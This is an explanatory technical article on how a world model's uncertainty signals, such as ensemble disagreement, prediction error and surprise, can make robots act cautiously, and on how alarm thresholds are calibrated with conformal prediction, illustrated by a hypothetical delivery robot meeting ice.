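# World-model uncertainty and prediction error as signals for cautious action

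## What is a world model, and how can its errors prompt caution?

A world model is a learned model that predicts what an agent will observe, or what state will follow, given the present state and an action. The agent may be a robot, a self-driving car or a player in a video game. Yann LeCun, who left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to found a company in this field, says in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) that a world model lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), adds two conditions that separate a world model from an ordinary forecasting model. The model must be able to predict many steps ahead, and its predictions must feed into decisions.

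Such a model is sometimes wrong, and its errors can serve as a warning. If several versions of the model predict different outcomes for the same action, or if the outcome differs from the prediction, the agent may be in a situation that its training did not cover. It can then slow down, choose a safer plan, ask a person for help or stop. Most of the difficulty is in making sure the warning comes when it should, and early enough for the agent to act on it.

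### A delivery robot meets ice

A hypothetical robot delivers parcels along pavements. (Its figures below are also invented.) Its developers trained its world model on camera images, wheel commands and the images that followed, all recorded between spring and autumn. One morning in December, the robot comes to a stretch of ice.

The first part of the model, the encoder, compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers called the latent state. In an influential early system by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, the encoder turned a 64-by-64-pixel image into 32 numbers, as Zidan and colleagues recount. The delivery robot's numbers might represent where the kerb is and how fast the robot is moving, though engineers don't assign them these meanings. One image cannot show everything that matters, such as a cyclist who has just passed behind a van, so many models also store information about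 earlier images and actions in the latent state.

The second part, the dynamics model, takes the latent state and a candidate action, such as braking, and predicts the next latent state. The program can repeatedly feed the latest prediction back in with another action to produce a sequence of imagined steps, called a rollout. Errors tend to grow along a rollout because each step builds on the errors in the previous prediction.

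A planner then turns predictions into actions while the robot is running. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical procedure for its small model of 15 million parameters. The planner encodes the present image and an image of the goal, draws candidate action sequences at random, rolls each one out in the model, and measures how far the final latent state is from the goal's. It keeps the best sequences, draws new ones near them and repeats. The agent carries out only the first few actions of the best plan before it observes again and replans, which limits how much the rollout's errors can build up.

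The alternative to a planner is a policy, a neural network that maps the state directly to an action. Developers can train a policy on imagined experience inside the world model. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3, which is trained this way and acts without lookahead. Its policy still takes the latent state as input, so the encoder and the memory keep running, and an engineer could still compare predictions with observations. Other designs discard the world model once training ends. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the safety literature, points out that a policy can retain the model's biases even when it no longer uses the model.

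On ice, a planner and a policy both go wrong because every recording shows the robot braking on dry pavement. There, the brakes take 2 metres per second off its speed every second, so from 1.5 metres per second it stops in about 0.6 metres. On ice, the brakes take off only a quarter as much, and stopping takes about 2.2 metres. The rollout predicts that the robot will stop before the kerb, but the robot slides into the road.

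Planning can also make the effects of a model's errors worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an agent searching for the actions with the best predicted outcome tends to find those the model is too optimistic about. A route across the ice might look attractive because the model is wrong about it.

### What different world models predict

World models differ mainly in what they predict. Pixel-predicting models such as Google DeepMind's Genie generate the next frames of video, which a person can inspect, though Wang and colleagues caution that a realistic picture can conceal wrong physics. The Dreamer family predicts latent states instead. DreamerV3 uses a recurrent network, which passes a running memory from step to step, and during training a decoder rebuilds each input from the latent state, which pushes the encoder to keep what the image contained. Its successor Dreamer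 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, introduce, replaces the recurrent network with a transformer, the architecture behind language models, and learns mostly from videos that carry no record of actions. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, also predicts latent states, but its training does not require it to rebuild the image. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, give the reason: a model that must predict pixels has to attend to unpredictable details such as the position of each blade of grass, and a JEPA can ignore them. (It might ignore a faint sheen on the pavement too.)

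A JEPA's encoder can learn to give every image nearly the same numbers, a failure researchers call collapse. The next state is then easy to predict, so the model's prediction error would stay near zero on ice, on gravel or in a river, and could not serve as a warning. Maes and colleagues prevent collapse with a second term in the training objective, which forces the latent states to spread out.

Most of these models also don't use language, so a person can't ask them whether they are sure, as one can ask a chatbot, though the chatbot's answer may be unreliable. V-JEPA 2's encoder learned from more than a million hours of video without any language, and Assran and colleagues joined it to a language model only so that it could answer questions about videos. The version that plans for robot arms outputs lists of numbers. Given an image of ice, a model like this returns a prediction in the same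 format as for dry pavement, with nothing to mark it as a guess. Even robot policies that take instructions in plain language have no mechanism to abstain, as Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) observe in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*. Engineers therefore have to measure uncertainty from outside the model, as a number, and decide what the robot does when that number is high.

### The signals

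The ice is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent was trained on and those it meets in use. Researchers call a situation unlike the training data out-of-distribution. The shift can be small. *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026), a newsletter from New York University's Center for Data Science, mentions a change in lighting and an object that weighs less than expected.

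Distribution shift became a concern in AI safety largely through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016), which warned that a system in unfamiliar conditions may perform badly and wrongly assume that it is performing well. Amodei and colleagues wanted a system to recognize when it is doing badly and then, ideally, to act conservatively or ask people, but they described how to respond as a mostly unexplored question. Later work such as *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) matches particular causes of shift with particular safety problems.

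An agent's epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what it has learned, so more data could reduce it. For example, a week of winter recordings would remove most of the robot's uncertainty about braking on ice. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world and remains however much data the agent has. Even after observing a million pedestrians, the robot would find it hard to predict whether an oncoming one will step left or right. If its caution grew in proportion to its total uncertainty, it would always move slowly on busy streets, even those it knows well.

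Developers usually try to pick out the epistemic part by measuring ensemble disagreement. They train several models separately and check how far their predictions differ for the same state and action. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) used five small predictors in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*. They explain that the predictors start from different random settings and see the data in a different order, so their predictions differ on unfamiliar inputs and converge where data is plentiful. With enough data, they converge even on random events, because each model learns to predict the average outcome. Disagreement about the pedestrian therefore fades with experience, although the pedestrian remains unpredictable.

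Sekar and colleagues designed their method to encourage exploration, not caution. Like the earlier *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019), it rewards an agent for going where the predictors disagree, because the agent will learn the most there. A cautious agent uses the same measure of disagreement as a penalty.

Prediction error is the difference between what the model predicted and what the agent then observed. On the ice, the model predicted that the robot would slow quickly, but the next images showed it hardly slowing. Surprise measures how improbable the observation was under the model, or how much it changed the model's probability estimates. Surprise therefore also depends on the range of outcomes the model predicted, so an error of half a metre is very surprising if that range was narrow and unremarkable if it was wide. Maes and colleagues tested their model on physically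 implausible events and found that it reliably detected them, although nobody had labelled any event as implausible during training.

### Before the action or after it

An agent can calculate disagreement inside a rollout, before it takes an action, because this requires only several predictions. To calculate prediction error, it must first observe the outcome. Sekar and colleagues note that, in exploration, methods based on prediction error therefore detect that a place was novel only after the agent has been there. *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play* (2023) rules out using such methods inside a planner for the same reason.

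This delay can leave the delivery robot too little room to stop. Suppose the ice lies just before the kerb, the robot plans to start braking one metre from the edge, and its model makes ten predictions a second. The first prediction error arrives a tenth of a second after the brakes go on. By then the robot has travelled 15 centimetres, so it has 85 centimetres left but needs about two metres to stop. Although the signal is correct and comes at the first possible moment, the robot still reaches the kerb at more than a metre per second. Wang and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case, in which a robot's internal state no longer tracks a hidden obstacle and delays in execution leave too little time to stop.

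If the ice had begun four metres earlier and the agent had touched the brakes there, the same error would have come in time. A prediction error is useful as a warning only if the agent can still recover when it appears. Amodei and colleagues observe that a quadcopter can explore fairly safely far from the ground, because a person or another controller has time to rescue it, but that some bad actions destroy the agent or trap it in a state it cannot leave. Prediction error from such an action comes too late, so only a signal the agent can read beforehand could prevent the first mistake.

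Disagreement can give an earlier warning than prediction error, but it isn't always more reliable, because it can fail to appear at all. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) reports an experiment very close to the ice example. A world model was trained on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car, then tested with a new slippery zone where the car travelled 1.5 times as fast as before. A disagreement score from an ensemble stayed below its alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle. Prediction error rose sharply as the car entered the zone, and a controller that used it steered the car away. This later signal worked because the car still had room to turn. This is only one simulated case, but I expect a disagreement score to miss black ice, which looks like wet pavement, in much the same way.

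### What the agent can do about it

The agent can respond to a high signal in several ways, listed here roughly from least to most disruptive to the task.

1. Discount the plan. The planner marks down routes whose outcome is doubtful, or trusts its rollouts for fewer steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists both. The delivery robot takes the salted side of the street.
2. Slow down. Stopping distance falls with the square of speed, so at half its usual speed the robot stops on ice in about 0.6 metres, the distance it needs at full speed on dry ground.
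3. Switch to a fallback, a simpler or safer policy that takes over from the usual one. Cao and Bansal hand control to a separately trained safety policy when the worst outcome consistent with recent prediction errors looks unsafe. The legged robot in *PROOF* (2026) walks without vision when the estimate from its depth camera is too uncertain. (That uncertainty comes from perception, not from a world model.) *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a controller that calculates which states lie within reach over a short horizon and gives way to a safety controller if any look unsafe.
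4. Gather information. The robot can move its camera closer, or tap its brakes while the kerb is still far off. A cheap, reversible test like this produces a prediction error before the action that matters. Amodei and colleagues recommend low-stakes experiments for the same reason.
5. Ask a person. This brings in knowledge that the robot lacks, but Amodei and colleagues note that there may be no time for it, and that the system may not know what to ask.
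6. Stop, and give up the task at least for now.

An agent need not try these responses in the order listed. In Zhong and colleagues' system, the robot brakes first when no candidate action passes the safety check. It then tries reversing to the last state that offered an acceptable action, then replans with more candidates, and only then calls a human operator. That order makes sense if stopping is quick and safe. Cao and Bansal likewise treat an unfinished task as much less serious than a failure, since the robot remains intact and can try again.

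But stopping is also an action with predicted consequences. The emergency stop that Zhong and colleagues propose relies on a braking manoeuvre that engineers verify in advance against a description of the robot, including its stopping distance. If a delivery robot on ice waited until the kerb to make an emergency stop, it would rely on the stopping distance in its model, which the ice has made wrong. It therefore has to slow down or test its brakes while it still has room.

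## How is a world model's uncertainty calculated?

Most warning signals come from a short calculation on the outputs of the world model or of a few small networks attached to it. Some of these calculations need only the current state and a candidate action, while others also need the next observation.

### Disagreement as a variance

Suppose the delivery robot carries K small models, and each takes a state s and an action a and predicts what follows. Let μₖ be the prediction of model k and μ̄ the average of all the predictions. Sekar and colleagues define disagreement as the variance of the predictions:

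D(s, a) = Σₖ (μₖ − μ̄)² / (K − 1)

For example, five models predict the robot's speed half a second after it starts braking from 1.5 metres per second. (All the robot's figures are again invented.) On dry pavement, which makes up the training data, they predict 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 metres per second. The average is 0.50, the squared differences from it add up to 0.0010, and dividing by four gives D = 0.00025. On fresh snow, which appears nowhere in the data, the same models predict 0.40, 0.55, 0.75, 0.95 and 1.10. The average is 0.75 and D is 0.08125, 325 times as high. D doesn't show which model is right, and the true speed could lie outside the range of all five.

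A real prediction is usually a long list of numbers. Each of Sekar and colleagues' five networks predicts 1,024. *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation* (2022) adds up the variances of all the entries, a sum called the trace of the covariance matrix. Latent numbers have no natural unit, so D means little until an engineer compares it with the same ensemble's values on familiar data.

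### Why the models agree in some places and not in others

Training corrects a network's errors only on recorded data, so the networks make similar predictions where recordings are plentiful. Where recordings are sparse, networks that fit the data equally well can make different predictions, depending largely on their random starting values. Similarly, two curves can pass through the same ten points and be far apart just beyond the last one.

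Developers can also train each model on different data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) gives each of five models its own dataset, drawn at random, with repeats, from the recorded transitions. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2018) explains that models trained on different samples will probably all make a generalization that the data support, but may disagree where the data don't support one. However, a sample of this kind contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) reports that such sampling made its networks worse. It instead trains each network, with five as the default number, on all the data and relies on random starting values and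 shuffled data order to make the networks differ.

Neither procedure forces the models to disagree on unfamiliar inputs. They share an architecture, a training method and most of their data, so they can all extrapolate to the same wrong answer, as may have happened in Cao and Bansal's slippery zone. Deep ensembles remain the usual choice for practical reasons. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) says they are widely regarded as the best-performing approach in practice, while *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that they have been criticized for their weak theoretical basis and heavy memory use.

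### Separating noise from ignorance

The variance of the predicted averages contains no estimate of how random the outcome itself is. To add one, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues have each network output both a mean μ and a variance σ². If y is the outcome that followed, training minimizes

½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / 2σ²

The loss penalizes an error more when the network predicted a small variance, and its logarithm term penalizes needlessly large variances. The loss is therefore lowest when the predicted variance matches the network's typical squared error in that kind of situation.

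One such network is not enough to detect unfamiliar situations. Chua and colleagues warn that its predicted variance takes arbitrary values on out-of-distribution inputs, where no data have corrected it. They combine several of these networks into what they call a probabilistic ensemble. Its total variance has two parts:

total variance = average of the σₖ² + variance of the μₖ

This is the law of total variance. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) identifies the average of the predicted variances as the aleatoric part and the variance of the means as the epistemic part.

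The split matters most for events that resemble the toss of a coin. Suppose each model predicts the probability p that an oncoming person will step to the left. The variance of a yes-or-no event is p(1 − p), so the aleatoric part is the average of p(1 − p) over the models and the epistemic part is the variance of p, as *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (2020) sets out. The table compares a pedestrian, of whom the robot has seen thousands, with a rider on a hoverboard, of whom it has seen none. (The epistemic part here divides by K and not by K − 1, so that the parts add up exactly.)

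| Oncoming person | Five predictions of p | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.250 | 0.000 | 0.250 |
| Hoverboard rider | 0.05, 0.10, 0.50, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.105 | 0.145 | 0.250 |

The total variance is 0.25 in both rows, the highest possible for a yes-or-no event. The epistemic part is high only for the hoverboard rider.

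Chua and colleagues extend the split to whole rollouts. They start with 20 copies of the current state, assign each copy to one of the five models, and at every step draw its next state at random from that model's predicted distribution. If each copy keeps the same model throughout, the spread among copies that share a model is aleatoric, and the spread between the models' averages is epistemic. If the copies switch models at every step, the two kinds of uncertainty mix and can't be separated this way.

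On four simulated control tasks, planners with probabilistic ensembles performed best on all but the simplest. Planners with a single network that predicted no variance did worst. These tests measured task performance, so they support modelling both kinds of uncertainty but don't show how well either would serve as a warning.

### Disagreement between whole distributions

Some researchers compare models' full predicted distributions, because the variance of the predicted means doesn't account for the spread each model predicts. Suppose two models predict mean speeds 20 centimetres per second apart. Their predictions conflict seriously if each has a spread of 1 centimetre per second, but nearly agree if each has a spread of 50 centimetres per second. The variance of the means is the same in both cases.

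Shyam and colleagues do this with entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is, which is one bit for a fair coin. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the entropy of the models' average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. For the pedestrian, the average prediction is fifty-fifty and so is each model's own, so both entropies are one bit and the divergence is about zero. For the hoverboard rider, the average prediction is also fifty-fifty, but most of the models are nearly certain, so the average entropy of their separate predictions is only 0.50 bits and the divergence is 0.50 bits.

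Shyam and colleagues prove that this divergence equals the information the agent can expect to gain from the outcome about which model is right. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same result for ensembles of neural networks. Pure noise scores close to zero because watching another coin toss teaches the agent nothing about the coin. Shyam and colleagues tested this by adding a state with random outcomes to a simulated chain of states. Their agent, which seeks out disagreement, slowed down but still explored the chain.

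For continuous quantities such as speed, the entropy of an average of several bell curves has no exact formula. Shyam and colleagues therefore substitute a related measure, the quadratic Rényi entropy, which does have one. The result is the Jensen–Rényi divergence, or JRD:

JRD = −ln[(1/K²) Σᵢⱼ Gᵢⱼ] + (1/K) Σᵢ ln Gᵢᵢ

Here Gᵢⱼ measures how much the predictions of models i and j overlap. For a single predicted number,

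Gᵢⱼ = exp[−(μᵢ − μⱼ)² / 2(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)] / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)

If all the models predict the same spread σ, the whole expression simplifies to

JRD = −ln[(1/K²) Σᵢⱼ exp(−(μᵢ − μⱼ)² / 4σ²)]

When the models make identical predictions, every term in the sum is 1 and the JRD is 0. When no two predictions overlap, only the K terms that pair a model with itself are nonzero, and the JRD reaches its maximum of ln K, which is 1.61 for five models. The next table applies the formula to the braking example.

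| Situation | Spread σ each model predicts (m/s) | Variance of the means | JRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry pavement | 0.1 | 0.00025 | 0.01 |
| Fresh snow | 0.1 | 0.081 | 1.02 |
| Fresh snow, wide predictions | 0.5 | 0.081 | 0.12 |
| Dry pavement, very narrow predictions | 0.005 | 0.00025 | 1.13 |

With wide predictions, the JRD on snow falls from 1.02 to 0.12, although the means are unchanged. The last row shows a weakness of the measure, because when the models predict speeds on dry pavement to within half a centimetre per second, trivial differences between them produce a higher score than fresh snow does. Shyam and colleagues anticipated a version of this problem in environments with almost no randomness, so they replace each predicted variance with a blend of 10% of its own value and 90% of a fixed upper limit.

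Researchers disagree about what the simpler measure, the variance of the means, captures. Sekar and colleagues treat it as epistemic uncertainty, in line with the law of total variance. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, call it total uncertainty and object that it also includes noise. The formula has no noise term, but noise can still affect the result through training. Models that learn from a limited number of noisy outcomes fit the noise differently, so their means differ more where outcomes are noisier.

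Seo and colleagues' experiments suggest that the choice between the JRD and the variance of the means affects efficiency more than safety. They built safety monitors for a simulated car using several signals and measured each monitor's average accuracy on safe and unsafe states. Accuracy was 94% with the JRD, 93% with the variance of the means, and 83% with the largest variance that any one model predicted, which mainly reflects noise. In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. It failed in 20% of attempts with the JRD and 18% with the variance of the means, but ran out of time in 8% and 28%, respectively.

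### A small ensemble on a large model

Training a large world model five times takes about five times as much compute, and the five results would be hard to compare because each encoder would learn its own encoding. The third latent number might track speed in one model and distance to the kerb in another, so the difference between them would be meaningless. Seyde, Schwarting and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Plan Optimistically*, avoid these problems by training several dynamics models on one shared encoder.

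Seo and colleagues found it less reliable to train the dynamics models alongside the encoder, because the latent states they have to predict keep changing while the encoder is still learning. They first finish training the world model, then freeze it and run the recorded data through it. They then train an ensemble of five small networks (ten for the simulated car) to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. Computing a new latent state and its uncertainty takes less than a tenth of a second on an ordinary desktop computer, and the ensemble uses 2 to 4 gigabytes of graphics memory. Sekar and colleagues also use small networks but train them alongside the world model.

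The small networks' disagreement measures how well the data constrain their own predictions, which is only a proxy for the large model's reliability, as Seo and colleagues acknowledge. All the small networks also receive the same latent state, so they can't disagree about details that the encoder has discarded.

### Signals that need the next observation

One-step prediction error is the simplest signal to calculate, and it requires a single model, not an ensemble. It is usually the squared difference between the predicted and observed images or latent states. If the robot on ice predicted a speed of 0.50 metres per second and then measured 1.25, the squared error is 0.56.

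Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. For a bell curve, this is the expression Lakshminarayanan and colleagues minimize in training, apart from a constant. With a predicted standard deviation of 0.1, the robot's error contributes 28 to the surprise. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it contributes 1.1. *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks* (2023) points out that squared error and surprise are equivalent if the model always predicts a standard deviation of one. An agent that relies on raw prediction error therefore assumes that every situation is equally noisy. Using the model's predicted standard deviation is an improvement only if it is realistic, and Seo and colleagues found that the standard deviation predicted by their recurrent world model did not faithfully reflect the noise.

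Bayesian surprise measures how much an observation changes a belief. Recurrent latent models such as Dreamer make it easy to calculate because they estimate each latent state twice. The model first predicts the state from the previous state and the action, which gives the prior. Once the image arrives, the encoder combines it with that prediction to infer the state again, which gives the posterior. Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, the average of ln(posterior/prior) weighted by the posterior. If both are bell curves with the same spread σ, it equals

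(posterior mean − prior mean)² / 2σ²

Suppose one latent number tracks speed, with a prior mean of 0.50 and a spread of 0.1. On dry pavement, the image moves the estimate to 0.52, and the Bayesian surprise, which is the divergence between the prior and the updated estimate, is 0.02. On ice, the image moves the estimate to 1.20, and the surprise is 24.5. The calculation needs no extra network, and this divergence is already a term in the training loss.

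Random events can still trigger this signal. If the prior gives a pedestrian even odds of stepping left or right and the image then shows which way they stepped, the divergence is one bit, however many pedestrians the robot has seen. An older form of Bayesian surprise, which *VASE* (2019) describes, measures the change in the agent's belief about the dynamics. That change fades once the agent has learned that the odds are even, but calculating it requires a probability distribution over possible models. Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues (2021), in *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise*, moved the calculation into a latent space so that it would need much less computation. Their results suggest that exploration guided by their version still works well when transitions are random.

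The choice between surprise and Bayesian surprise may matter little. *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks* tested both measures on sequences that showed physically possible and impossible events, and found only slight differences between the two measures.

### Measuring familiarity directly

Two other methods test whether an input resembles the training data, without predicting what will happen next. Random network distillation, which Sekar and colleagues cite among earlier exploration methods, starts with a network f whose random weights never change. Developers train a second network g to reproduce f's output on the training data. The signal for an input x is the squared difference between g(x) and f(x), which tends to be large when x is unlike the data g was trained on. Randomness in the world doesn't directly add to the signal, because f always gives the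 same output for the same input. At run time, the method needs one pass through each network.

A density model estimates how common each kind of input x was in training, and the uncertainty signal is −ln p(x), where p(x) is the estimated density. The choice of x greatly affects accuracy. In Seo and colleagues' car simulation, a monitor that used the density of the latent state and the action together averaged 92% accuracy. With the latent state alone, the average fell to 77%, and the monitor recognized only 56% of the unsafe states.

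The imagined rollouts explain the drop. When the car drove into a region missing from the training data, the world model predicted that it would next be back in a familiar, safe spot. That predicted state looked normal, and only the step leading to it was strange. An agent that checks whether imagined states are familiar should therefore check whether the action is familiar too.

### The same number can drive opposite behavior

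Most of these measures come from research on curiosity. *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) rewarded agents for surprise. Sekar and colleagues' agent, Plan2Explore, trains a policy inside its world model with disagreement as the only reward. It then runs that policy in the environment, adds the results to its data and retrains, which lowers disagreement in the places it has visited.

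After exploring, the agent receives a task and learns it in imagination, with no further practice in the environment. Across 20 simulated control tasks with camera images as input, it almost matched a Dreamer agent that had received the task's rewards all along. A version that could seek out disagreement only one step beyond the states it had already visited did worse. The disagreement was therefore informative enough to guide the agent to states it had never visited, and a cautious agent also needs disagreement to be informative about such states.

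Turning curiosity into caution can be as simple as changing a sign. Seyde and colleagues score a policy by

μ + βσ

where μ is the average return that an ensemble predicts and σ is the standard deviation of those predictions. They use a positive β to explore and note that a negative β gives a safe objective. Suppose the delivery robot's ensemble predicts a return of 10 with a standard deviation of 1 for the salted street, and 12 with a standard deviation of 4 for a short cut across the snow. With β = 1, the short cut wins by 16 to 11. With β = 0, it still wins, by 12 to 10. With β = −1, the salted street wins by 9 to 8.

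A developer may want both behaviors at different times. *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics* (2023) adds the JRD to the robot's objective as a bonus, but only during training. The delivery robot could be rewarded for disagreement while it practises on snow in an empty car park, where a skid would do little harm. When it returned to the street, disagreement would be penalized instead, but its models' predictions about snow would now agree, so the penalty for driving on snow would be smaller.

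## How is the alarm threshold set?

To turn a signal into an alarm, an engineer must choose the threshold at which the agent reacts to it. The delivery robot will stop at every puddle if the threshold is too low and slide into the road if it is too high.

### Why a raw score has no natural cut-off

The alarm threshold could be set from the task if an ensemble's spread accurately estimated its error. A robot with half a metre to spare, for example, would stop whenever the estimated error exceeded half a metre. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, found that the spread of a four-legged robot's published world model was too inaccurate for this. Over rollouts of a hundred steps, disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But only 4.6% of errors were within one standard deviation, compared with the roughly 68% expected. This was partly because the software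 fed the ensemble's average prediction back to every member at each step, which kept the members from drifting apart as errors built up. When each member continued from its own predictions, the figure rose to 33%. The test covered only one robot with one gait, but it shows that a score can rank errors well without accurately estimating their size.

Engineers can instead tune the threshold by hand until the alarm works on some test anomalies. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, object that this requires knowing something about the anomalies in advance. A threshold tuned on gravel and spilled oil may not suit other anomalies. The best threshold also varies between environments. For a detector based on errors in predicted images, the best thresholds they found ranged from 0.5 in two Atari games to 7 for a simulated walking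 figure. For an older detector, they ranged from one ten-millionth to one tenth.

Their own method has no threshold to tune. It flags a step when Bayesian surprise exceeds the amount by which the new image improves the estimate made by a copy of the model with blank memory. The false alarm rate was about 1% or lower in their simulated environments, but no theorem limits it in other environments.

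Setting the threshold slightly too high can make the monitor miss many unsafe states. In a car simulation by Seo and colleagues, the monitor detected 95% of unsafe states with a calibrated threshold, but only 43% after they raised the threshold by 0.3.

### Calibrating on normal runs

Conformal prediction sets the threshold from normal runs alone. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a surgical robot operating in simulation and on synthetic tissue. A world model trained only on successful demonstrations scores how unusual the latest camera image is, given the preceding images and commands. The calibration has four steps.

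1. Hold out N successful runs that played no part in training.
2. Reduce each run to one number, its highest score.
3. Sort the N numbers from smallest to largest.
4. Choose a false-alarm rate α, and take as the threshold the number in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

Huang and colleagues held out 19 runs for each task and chose α = 0.05. With the 19 peaks sorted from smallest to largest, the threshold is at position (19 + 1) × (1 − 0.05) = 19, which is the largest peak.

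This works because, if the next successful run arises under the same conditions as the previous 19, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest peak. The new run therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the others. The scores don't have to follow a bell curve, and the world model doesn't have to be accurate. If the delivery robot makes 19 normal deliveries and the peaks in its Bayesian surprise range from 0.9 to 6.2, the threshold is 6.2, and the surprise of 24.5 on ice sets off the alarm.

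The number of runs limits how low α can go. With 18 runs and α = 5%, the threshold would have to be the nineteenth of 18 numbers. A false-alarm rate of 1% requires at least 99 runs. The "+ 1" in the formula keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α. With 20 runs and α = 5%, the threshold is the largest peak, and a new run exceeds it with probability 1/21, or 4.8%. Without the "+ 1", the threshold would be the second-largest peak, and the probability would be 2/21, or 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits the "+ 1", so it treats its false-alarm rate as approximate.

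*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that, even with the correction, the 5% is an average over the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. A single set of 19 runs may contain only runs with low scores, which would set the threshold too low. If the runs are independent, the chance that the threshold's true false-alarm rate exceeds 10% is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. The 5% bound also applies to each alarm separately. Huang and colleagues calibrate one threshold for a fixed camera and another for a camera on the robot's wrist, so the bound for an operator who responds to either alarm is 10%.

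### Why the calibration uses whole runs

The ranking argument depends on exchangeability, which means that the scores would be equally probable in any order. Scores from single time steps aren't exchangeable, because each score is usually close to the one a tenth of a second earlier, and a run on a bumpy street has high scores throughout. Nineteen runs of a thousand steps each therefore provide 19,000 scores but far fewer independent pieces of evidence.

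Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) monitor two-armed robots that handle cables in data centres. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, they summarize each run in one number, its peak score, so the steps within a run may depend on one another as long as the runs themselves are exchangeable. They first smooth the scores over a window of 50 steps so that one noisy reading doesn't determine the peak.

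Scoring whole runs also makes the false-alarm rate more useful. A guaranteed rate of 0.1% per step would still allow false alarms in 63% of thousand-step runs if the steps were independent.

Seo and colleagues use a high quantile of each run's scores, whereas Huang and colleagues use the maximum. Using a quantile makes the threshold less sensitive to noise but weakens the guarantee against false alarms. If the quantile is the 95th percentile, a normal run of 1,000 steps can contain 50 false alarms and still meet the guarantee.

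A threshold can also vary during the run. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) argues that a fixed threshold ignores how scores naturally rise and fall over a task, so it adds a calibrated margin to the average score at each time step. The threshold might then be higher at step 200, for example, if that is when the robot usually grasps an object. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) keeps the threshold constant because unfamiliar conditions can change the robot's speed, so the grasp may no longer happen at step 200. A constant threshold therefore seems safer for an alarm meant for unfamiliar conditions.

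### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee limits false alarms in successful runs that resemble the calibration runs, but it doesn't limit misses. An engineer could replace the world model with a random number generator, calibrate it on 19 runs, and get the same guarantee. The alarm would then go off in about 5% of successful runs and about 5% of failures. Huang and colleagues tested two scores computed from the same world model and calibrated on the same runs. One detected 95.6% of failures and the other 4.1%, although neither gave false alarms in more than 2.5% of successful runs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* explains that limiting misses would require either data on failures or assumptions about what unfamiliar situations are like.

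The guarantee also stops holding when conditions change, which is when the agent most needs the alarm. Ward and colleagues list sensor drift, worn hardware and different operators among the causes. After the first snowfall, the delivery robot's alarm might go off all day on streets where the robot drives well, or stay silent on ice, and the 5% figure would not rule out either problem.

A change in the agent's own behavior is enough to make a calibrated threshold inaccurate. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, took a fixed world model and 192 recorded movements of a real robot arm. They set a threshold that 90% of prediction errors should stay below, using a sample weighted towards small movements, and tested it on a sample weighted towards large ones. Only 55% of the errors stayed below it, so an alarm using that threshold would have gone off on 45% of steps instead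 of 10%. This is a problem for cautious agents because a planner that starts avoiding uncertain actions is changing its own behavior.

Mittal and Gupta repaired the threshold by giving more weight to the kinds of calibration examples that are more common in use. This brought the figure back to about 91%, but 500 weighted examples carried only as much information as 73 ordinary ones. The repair also assumes that the same action in the same state still has the same range of outcomes. This assumption fails on ice, where the same braking command produces a different result.

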